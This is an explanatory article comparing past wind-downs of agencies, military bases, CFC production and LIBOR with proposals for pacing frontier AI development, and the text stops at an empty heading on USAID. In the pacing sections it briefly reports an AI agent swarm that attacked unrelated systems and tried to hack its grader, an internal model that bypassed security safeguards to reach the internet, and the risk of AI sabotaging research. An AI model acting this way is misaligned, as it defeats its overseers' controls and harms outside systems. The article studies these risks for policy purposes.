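# Managed wind-downs of powerful institutions as precedents for controlled AI transitions

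## What a managed wind-down is and how to tell whether it was orderly

Governments, companies and armed forces sometimes shrink, close or give up a capability that outsiders had come to depend on or fear. Some of these endings go well and others badly, even when the same authority orders both. In 1995 the US Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage. Lewis (2002) notes in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Congress created a Surface Transportation Board within the Department of Transportation to carry on the commission's remaining duties. The same Congress cut off the funding of the US Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century and was responsible for making mining safer. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) report in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that the bureau was gone within three months and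 that more than 1,200 people lost their jobs.

A managed wind-down is the planned reduction, closure or surrender of an institution or capability, with someone responsible for the process until it ends. In a collapse, money, staff or authority runs out with no plan and nobody in charge of what happens next. A collapse can become a managed wind-down partway through if a court or government takes over the closure.

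Unlike a wind-down, reform and takeover both keep the capability going. The March of Dimes, an American charity that fought polio, turned to other diseases after the Salk vaccine arrived. Birchall, in *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs*, cites it as an organisation that escaped closure by changing its purpose, which makes it a reform. In a takeover, another body absorbs the staff and the work, as the US Geological Survey did in 1995 with most of the National Biological Service. The Interstate Commerce Commission is a borderline case because it also had a successor, but the new board received only the commission's remaining duties.

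### Four tests of order

A wind-down is orderly when essential services continue, nobody comes to serious harm, dates and costs stay near the plan, and the old capability does not return unplanned. In practice, a wind-down can meet some of these criteria and fail others, so each is worth checking separately.

Continuity concerns essential functions, meaning services whose sudden loss would harm people outside the institution that provides them. Much of what any organisation does is not essential in this sense, and losing it is little evidence of whether the wind-down was orderly. Continuity holds if users still have the essential service the day after closure, from any supplier. That usually takes a fallback, an arrangement agreed in advance that takes over when the old one stops, such as the Surface Transportation Board.

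The harm test covers what the ending itself does to staff, customers, neighbours and bystanders. It needs a threshold for serious harm, because almost every closure harms someone, though reasonable people will disagree about where to set it. It also needs a baseline that separates harm caused by the closure from harm caused by what is being closed. Birchall, drawing on earlier research, relates that Japan went on isolating leprosy patients long after scientists knew that most cases did not require it. The harm from continuing that policy is a strong argument for ending it sooner, but it should not count against the ending itself.

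Dates and costs can be compared with a plan only if someone wrote the plan down beforehand. Without a written plan, a closure does not count as orderly on this test just because it was quick or cheap. The costs should include those that appear late and fall on other people. Public utilities in the US Pacific Northwest saved money in the short term by cancelling planned nuclear power stations. But they had issued bonds to buy the reactors, and electricity rates were forecast to need to rise by 700 to 800% to cover them. The political scientist Peter deLeon used the case, which Birchall retells, to show how weak the economic argument for ending something can be.

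Unplanned return takes the longest to judge, and the old capability may come back under another name. Oklahoma abruptly shut its public training schools, but their mandate moved to psychiatric hospitals, where the policy continued. An intended return is different. In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists called a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* traces how the halt gave way to federal guidelines in June 1976 and then to local rules. The biologists had asked for a pause until someone had assessed and addressed the risks, so resuming research under those rules was part of the plan.

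The closure of the Bureau of Mines passes some of these tests and fails others. It was fast, and it lasted. Fifteen years later, Boin and colleagues still counted the bureau as gone. Mine inspection continued because a separate agency had taken it over in 1973. But 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months, and Lewis adds that most of the bureau's functions disappeared with it. Whether any of those functions was essential is debatable. The harm to staff is harder to dispute, and the closure's speed, which otherwise looks like a success, caused much of it.

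### Why institutions are hard to end

Political scientists long assumed that government bodies hardly ever end. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 had disappeared. Boin and colleagues report this as 15% of the agencies on the 1923 list, while Lewis reports it as 27 out of 421, a total that includes younger agencies. Kaufman called the work a pilot investigation and admitted that his selection heavily favoured long-lasting bodies. He suspected that survival depended on how well an organisation adapted to its surroundings, and in later work he attributed much of it to chance.

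Eugene Bardach, writing in the same year, treated termination as a political process. In Birchall's summary, Bardach held that ending a policy is "exceedingly difficult", that people rarely attempt it and that attempts rarely succeed. Policies end with either a whimper, which is a long decline in resources, or a bang, which Bardach thought more common. A bang comes after a long political struggle, when power changes hands and the new holders settle the matter with a single authoritative decision.

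Birchall studied an abrupt termination in New Zealand. A Labour-led government had set up two programmes to cut public-sector carbon emissions, one for 34 core departments and the other for local councils. A National-led government took office in November 2008 and ended both. Birchall interviewed the managers who ran the programmes and concluded that political ideology was the main reason, though cost and inefficiency played some part.

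If endings depend on a change of power, something must be holding them back the rest of the time. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, called termination emotionally unpalatable as well as politically difficult, and offered six reasons why public bodies last so long. Birchall sets out deLeon's list of obstacles:

- People dislike admitting that the thinking behind a programme was wrong.
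- Founders build institutions to outlast changes of government.
- Organisations change their goals when the old ones lapse.
- Staff, clients and neighbours form coalitions against closure.
- The law demands due process, which takes time.
- Closing writes off what the government has already spent, and a replacement costs money to start.

A coalition of patients, staff and local residents held off the closure of the US National Hansen's Disease Center, a leprosy hospital, for nearly 50 years. DeLeon's remedy was to give agencies internal incentives to evaluate their own programmes and end the deficient ones. Two decades later deLeon (1997), in *Afterward*, still judged termination "not easy", especially when self-interest unites unlikely allies against it.

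Lewis revisited the question with better data. Kaufman had taken two snapshots fifty years apart, so he missed any agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. He had also looked only at executive departments, where agencies may last longer than elsewhere. Lewis followed every agency he could find that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, using the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished bodies. He left out advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies, which gave him 426 agencies and 6,550 observations, one for each agency in each year of its life. He counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, its place in government and its functions all changed. He did not count a new name alone or a transfer of the whole agency to a larger one.

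By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies were gone, so agencies are far from immortal. Lewis's article gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the research.

Lewis then asked what raised the risk. He estimated a hazard rate, the probability that an agency ends at a given age if it has survived until then. In the model he used, each factor multiplies a baseline hazard:

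h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here t is the agency's age, h₀(t) is the baseline, each x is a circumstance such as war or a change of president, and each b is the circumstance's estimated weight. When the president is from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created, the weight is 0.52. Since exp(0.52) is about 1.7, the risk rises by roughly two-thirds. The risk about doubles when one party holds both the presidency and Congress. Agencies based on a statute face about half the risk of those based on an executive order.

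This changed Kaufman's picture by showing that endings were common and that their timing followed politics more closely than chance would explain. It supports Bardach's view that a change of power matters, but gives much less support to his view that endings are rare.

The partisan explanation for closures needs some caution. Boin and colleagues traced 63 organisations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress when 83% of the others ended, so the founders' own party closed most of them, and some had been designed to be temporary.

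In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that deficits made terminations less likely and surpluses made them more likely, although a later study by another researcher found no significant effect. Carpenter and Lewis assume that termination is costly because it is irreversible and a replacement is expensive. If they are right, governments are least able to pay for a termination when they most want the savings.

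Estimates of how often public organisations end also depend on what researchers count as an ending. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies and found that the share of organisations that ended ranged from 37% to 75%. The studies cover periods of different lengths, but the yearly rates also vary, from 0.4% to 3.1%. Some researchers count only outright abolition, while others include mergers, splits or even a change of name. Kuipers and colleagues would drop the language of life and death and record what kind of "transition" each organisation went through.

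That advice matters because organisations end far more often than their functions do. Lewis says that when Congress terminates an agency, it usually transfers the work to another, and *The Dynamics of Policy Change*, an article on policy succession, says that most policies that end have a successor. Such transfers help continuity, but they are bad for anyone who wanted the capability to stop, because the people and knowledge move to another organisation. A planner who wants to keep services running and also end the capability has to separate the two before the organisation closes.

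Kaufman and Lewis studied whether agencies ended, and Lewis also studied why, but neither assessed how well the endings went. Most of their agencies were also modest compared with an army or an arsenal. For precedents on that larger scale, BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* lists four states that willingly disposed of all their own nuclear weapons: South Africa and three that had inherited them from the Soviet Union.

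### The AI events that need precedents

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Its developer builds it in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file. Compute means the chips and computing operations that developers use to train, study and run models.

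Three events in AI could call for something like a managed wind-down. One is slower development, whether through a pause, a required delay or a staged release. The closest precedents are past attempts to slow research, some of which did not go as intended. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. They refused, but some journals agreed to hold papers back. *Issues in Science and Technology* recounts that Soviet physicists noticed the gap in the *Physical Review*, took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow harder. A slowdown may therefore speed up rivals who can see it but have not joined it.

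Another case is the withdrawal of a model that people already use. Continuity then depends on whether users have a substitute that does the same work. The risk of return is unusual because a withdrawn model can run again wherever someone has kept the weights and has enough compute. To rebuild the Bureau of Mines, by contrast, Congress would have to find money, premises and more than a thousand staff.

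The remaining event is the failure of an AI company. Its customers may lose the service overnight, while the weights and chips pass to whoever buys or seizes them. Unless a court, a government or a buyer then takes responsibility for the process, the company has collapsed, and there is no plan to judge the outcome against.

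## What a controlled AI transition would involve

A controlled AI transition is a planned and managed slowdown of AI development, withdrawal of a model or closure of a company. As of December 2026, the most detailed designs are for slowdowns. Their supporters call this "pacing", which *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines as stepping in to delay AI from reaching a given level of capability. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and drafts AI policy.

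Pacing gained support inside the industry during 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. If this happens fast enough, developers may not have time to test and control what they build. Most of the designs therefore restrict how companies use AI in research, and some also restrict training.

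### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for slower gains in AI capability in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet.

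The essay set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

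Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Companies would keep training models through every step but would spend more time making them safe, and evaluators would confirm that work.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for US legislation on risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. For pacing, Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. Such a block has no fixed length and ends when the developer has made the improvements.

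Someone then has to judge whether the improvements are good enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government power to block models but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. The waiting period and the compute cap are attempts at limits that need less judgement.

### Waiting periods

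A waiting period is a required delay before a developer may use a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen the delay substantially. It applies to research use, so it would not by itself stop a company from selling the model.

A more detailed version comes from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It would work like this:

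1. A legislature sets the length of the wait, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90.
2. During training the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. For each one it wants to use, it sends an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. The clock starts when the auditor has the hash.
3. Until the time is up, the developer may test that checkpoint for safety and carry on training it, but may not use it inside the company for anything else.
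4. In an emergency the auditor may release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage. The legislature or a standards body then confirms or revokes the release.

The rule covers a family of models as soon as one checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Each wait ends on a set date, which makes compliance simple to judge, but a bad test result would not extend it. A wait could instead last until the developer meets some condition, though that would require the contested judgements that a set date avoids.

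*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) includes a much longer delay among its options. Companies could use a model for AI research only once perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. The delay would slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI, and it would postpone the point at which AI could sabotage research or shape the next model to serve its own goals.

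### Caps on compute for research

A research compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of 15% from January 2027. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each by whether it contributes to capability, and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks.

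In one worked example, a company starts by spending 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. It then cuts capability research to 19%, raises the customer share to 51%, and gives more compute to safety work. Keeping services running is therefore less of a problem than in most wind-downs, because more compute would be available to serve users of existing models.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define it crisply and that many cases are borderline, since safety work can also make a model more useful. Lifland and colleagues proposed an answer in August. Companies would devote at least 70% of compute to customers and 25% to safety work, and would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company would then gain little by disguising capability research as safety work,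 because its rivals could read it.

Lifland argues that almost every form of pacing needs audited reports on compute, even a waiting period before deployment, because a company could otherwise do forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps on AI R&D compute to waiting periods, though they would ideally use both. They say a cap slows research at once, while the benefits of a delay build up over the longer term.

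### Agreements between states and a proposed US ban

Larsen and Dean see their cap as a way to gain time for something more durable. One candidate is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown led by the United States and China. Over roughly a decade, developers would keep building more capable models, but in stages, and use them for safety research. Companies could also agree to use safer but less efficient methods, because no competitor would gain by refusing.

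One version of Plan A would make almost all training code and algorithms public while keeping weights secret. Outside experts could then examine the research, and regulators in different countries could compare their rules. Computing capacity would continue to grow, so if the agreement failed, both sides could resume racing with far more chips. To reduce this danger, Plan A would place new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither the United States nor China could easily defend its chips there, so each would destroy its own if it left the agreement. A supplement to Plan A estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years.

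The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms. The United States and China would form an executive council, which other powerful states might join, and as many countries as possible would sign the agreement.

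The limits rest on the amount of computation in a training run, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement prohibits training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and the authorities monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train without approval.

Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would let developers do more with the permitted compute. People could keep using current models, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Member governments could impose sanctions and visa bans on violators and, if those failed, disrupt the work by other means.

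Such a halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment research, which tries to make AI act as its developers intend, has a record of success over several years and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project for further development. They concede that there is not yet the political will for such an agreement and that further advances in AI would make it less effective.

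The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would begin with a single country. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as the magazine Reason described in November 2026 in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. Reason objects that the list of traits is so broad that it would cover systems already in use, but developers could work around a list that was too narrow. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

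### What companies and the White House have done

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Despite its title, the accord is about frontier AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

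- internal controls on capabilities and alignment, including checks that models do not break into other systems;
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The four layers would help outsiders verify a slowdown, but they do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

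Anthropic has gone further on its own by postponing the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety progress was inadequate by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company is also trying out a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier. OpenAI had delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

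Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pre-training. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pre-training another model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would invite whistleblowers. Audited reports on compute would help settle this.

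Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision with Amodei at all. He agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed rules for the race. His concern also applies to the January deadline, because the company that profits from the next model will decide whether it is safe enough to start training that model.

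### How much time the measures would buy

Lifland has estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI).

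| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
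| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% research compute cap | Rapid self-improvement ("intelligence explosion") | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

The gap between two weeks of waiting and six weeks without pre-training arises because a waiting period, if it lasts throughout takeoff, applies to every new model. Researchers therefore always work with slightly older AI, which slows their research on the next model. That model then arrives later and starts its own wait later. These delays add up, so a 60-day waiting period can delay AI progress by more than 60 days.

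The loss also grows as progress accelerates. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that AI's contribution to research speed doubles every *d* days. If researchers have to use a model that is *L* days old, they get only this fraction of the contribution:

2^(−L/d)

With a 60-day wait and a doubling time of one year, they lose about 11% of it. If the doubling time falls to 60 days, they lose half. A waiting period therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest. It cannot stop the loop, because researchers still have the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

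The six-week delay happens only once, and Lifland assumes that other research continues during it. When pre-training begins, the company can use what its researchers learned during the delay to make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

These numbers are rough. Lifland's are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The 60 to 90 day estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental model improvement. Lifland calls that coverage generous because a real rule might cover only large jumps. Anthropic's 14-day wait is one company's trial, not a rule in force throughout takeoff. Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm Lifland's, because both depend on the same group's account of how AI speeds up research. Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate and say they are not very confident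 in any detail of their proposal.

Even so, the estimates are a problem for Amodei's plan. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay those capabilities by that much. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, and he may be right if it is measured against the gap between leading US companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks can erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

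### Whether to pause, pace or carry on

Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so slowing down now gives them something to study.

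The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland's reason is that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that a pause by the United States alone might provide about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement might provide a couple of years.

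The two sides mainly disagree about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If a year or two is enough, the United States and its allies might manage most of it by themselves, and a pause would give up benefits for little gain. If it takes a decade, no domestic measure is sufficient and an agreement with China is essential. Amodei's plan also includes international coordination, so the two sides partly disagree about how much depends on it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, so the AI Futures Project's longer estimate also rests on judgement.

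People who oppose any slowing of AI can point to the benefits it would delay. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, each year of delay will mean deaths that could have been prevented. That counts heavily against a halt lasting decades, even one that leaves existing models in use, but much less against a delay of a few months.

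Opponents also fear losing to China. Anthropic shares this concern and argues that democracies must lead in AI. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to attempt pacing but still thinks a full pause looks like a blunder if the country resumes later from a weaker position. A pause could also leave a compute overhang, in which unused computing capacity builds up and causes a jump in capability when the pause ends.

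Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that should last longer than a few months' lead in research. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models and methods to copy or steal. But China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, and export controls might fail. The American margin looks sufficient for a short slowdown, but it becomes less reliable the longer the slowdown lasts.

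### What the designs need from history

Past wind-downs are useful to the extent that they solved the practical problems a controlled AI transition would face. Each design needs a start date, an authority that can enforce it, proof that developers comply, someone to bear the cost and a way to end. Anthropic's training delay has a date and someone in charge, but the company pays for the delay, supplies the evidence and decides when it ends.

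| Design | Date | Authority | Proof | Payment | Way to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking models above a threshold | When a model reaches the threshold | A government agency with a defined procedure | Tests by licensed evaluators | Developers bear the cost of waiting | Safety improves to match capability |
| Waiting period | A common start for all frontier developers | An agency that can lengthen the wait | Records of which models researchers used, and when | Developers lose research time | Each wait expires, but someone must decide when to drop the rule |
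| Research compute cap | January 2027, as proposed | Companies at first, then a regulator | Audited reports on all compute | Extra sales to customers may offset some of the loss | A more durable agreement replaces it |
| Plan A | A joint start by the United States and China | National regulators working under an agreement | Monitored chips and open research | Subsidies for safety research, and perhaps compensation for lost trade secrets | High confidence that developers can build the most dangerous systems safely |
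| International halt | A deadline for declaring and moving chips | A US–Chinese executive council | Inspections, interviews and intelligence | Security and access to AI infrastructure for states that join | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The day the law takes effect | Congress and a new federal department | Tests for the listed traits | Any compensation that Congress chooses to grant | Repeal or amendment by Congress |

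## Deciding to close and setting the date

People who stand to lose from a closure usually have months or years to overturn it. If they expect the date to slip, they put off preparing, and their unreadiness then becomes a reason for delay. The US Congress had this problem with military bases, and after closing almost none for more than a decade, it changed how it decided on closures.

### The base closure commissions

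In the 1970s Congress began to require notice of each proposed military base closure and reports on its economic, environmental and strategic consequences. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that these rules effectively blocked closures between 1977 and 1988. A base brings jobs to one district, while every taxpayer shares the savings from closing it. The district's representatives therefore fight hard to keep it, and hardly anyone has as strong a reason to oppose them.

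A law of October 1988 had the Secretary of Defense appoint a bipartisan commission to draw up one list, which Congress could accept or reject only as a whole. The round succeeded, but the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* records complaints of partisanship in the choice of bases. Under a 1990 law, the president therefore nominated the members of later commissions and the Senate confirmed them. These commissions ran rounds in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. The 2005 round worked as follows, with the deadlines that GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2005) sets out:

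1. The Secretary of Defense sent a list to the commission by 16 May, based on criteria in the law.
2. The commission reviewed the list, changed it where it saw fit and reported to the president by 8 September.
3. The president accepted or rejected the whole list.
4. The list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting all of it.
5. The Department of Defense had two years to begin the closures and six years to finish them.

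Before 1988, bases stayed open if Congress did nothing, but under the new procedure the listed bases closed unless Congress rejected the whole list. Members could not remove individual bases or trade votes to save each other's. A member could still vote against the list and tell local voters so without stopping the closures. In October 2005, the House defeated a resolution to reject that year's list by 324 votes to 85.

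Local pressure continued, and some of it shifted to the commission. In 2005 the commission kept open a submarine base in Connecticut and a naval shipyard in Maine that the Pentagon had wanted to close. The process also depended on trust that nobody would tamper with the list afterwards. President Clinton accepted the 1995 list but tried to save jobs at two air force depots, in California and Texas, by having private contractors take over the work there. Many in Congress saw this as electioneering, which was one reason Congress authorised no new round for years.

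The first four commissions made 499 recommendations, of which 451 survived, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2001). Those rounds closed 97 major bases, and the 2005 round closed another 24. GAO's *Military Base Closures* reports that the first four rounds had saved an estimated net $28.9 billion by 2003 and were expected to save about $7 billion a year after that. GAO called these estimates imprecise because the armed services had not updated them regularly. The estimates also left out some costs, including $1.9 billion that federal agencies had spent on redevelopment and similar help.

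The 2005 round did much worse against its plan. According to GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures*, the commission had forecast net savings of about $36 billion over 20 years. By 2011, one-time costs had grown from $21 billion to about $35 billion, and expected 20-year net savings had fallen to about $10 billion. GAO's *Military Bases* (2013) found that the Pentagon's cost model was reasonable but that many of the figures officials had entered were too low.

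Congress has not authorised a round since. *Base Instincts* (2025), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, largely attributes this to those costs and to fears for local economies. The commissions could make a closure hold once Congress had limited its own power to intervene, but Congress had to agree to that limit each time.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a schedule for reducing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosols. Governments agreed to hold CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, to cut both by 20% from mid-1993 and to reach a 50% cut from mid-1998. The treaty defines consumption as:

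production + imports − exports

The limits therefore applied to new supply, and people could go on using the refrigerators they already owned.

Countries could seek exemptions for uses that were necessary for health and safety, or critical to the functioning of society, if no feasible substitute existed. Asthma inhalers were exempted on this basis and contained CFCs for years after the general ban. Poorer countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply. From 1991 a Multilateral Fund paid the agreed extra costs of their switch, and richer countries have since put more than $4 billion into it. Members of the treaty had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later had to stop exporting to them as well, so a country that stayed out lost both customers and suppliers.

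The treaty also lets members speed up cuts to chemicals already on its list. They can tighten a chemical's schedule by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The new schedule binds all members six months after formal notice, without ratification. Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

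Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. As evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew and DuPont and other manufacturers developed substitutes, members agreed in 1990 to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline up to the start of 1996. Poorer countries stopped production in 2010.

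Nearly every government had accepted a date for ending CFCs, but the old capability came back for a while, and detecting it required measuring the air. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one major CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

### The end of LIBOR

LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, was a family of interest rates based on large banks' daily estimates of what they would pay to borrow from one another. Payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it. Traders had manipulated it, and by 2017 the banks did very little of the borrowing it was supposed to measure. For one currency and loan length, around a dozen banks had made only 15 qualifying transactions in all of 2016.

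Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gave that figure in a speech in July 2017. He warned that after the end of 2021 the FCA would no longer persuade or compel banks to submit estimates, which gave markets almost four and a half years to prepare. When the pandemic struck in 2020, the FCA kept to that date, and in March 2021 it announced the final timetable. Banks would stop submitting estimates for most of the rates at the end of 2021 and for the main dollar rates on 30 June 2023. The later dollar date gave many old contracts time to run out, while US regulators kept the problem from growing by telling banks to stop writing new ones by the end of 2021.

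Many contracts had a fallback clause, but its authors had been thinking of an interruption of a few days. Some clauses told the parties to ask banks for quotes. Others kept the last published rate in force, which would have turned a floating-rate loan into a fixed-rate one. In October 2020 the derivatives industry's trade association published a better clause, and two firms that both signed up could apply it to all their existing derivatives with each other at once. It set the new rate as follows:

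replacement rate = compounded overnight rate + fixed spread

The spread was the median gap between LIBOR and the compounded overnight rate over the previous five years. Lenders needed it because LIBOR included a charge for the risk that a bank might fail, which is mostly absent from overnight rates. For three-month dollar LIBOR the spread was about 0.26 percentage points.

Some contracts, such as bonds that required the consent of scattered holders, were almost impossible to change. For these, the FCA required LIBOR's administrator to publish a temporary "synthetic" rate, which used a similar formula and needed no estimates from banks. The last of these rates ended on 30 September 2024. The United States also passed a law in 2022 that supplied a replacement rate for contracts with no workable fallback.

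### The closure of USAID

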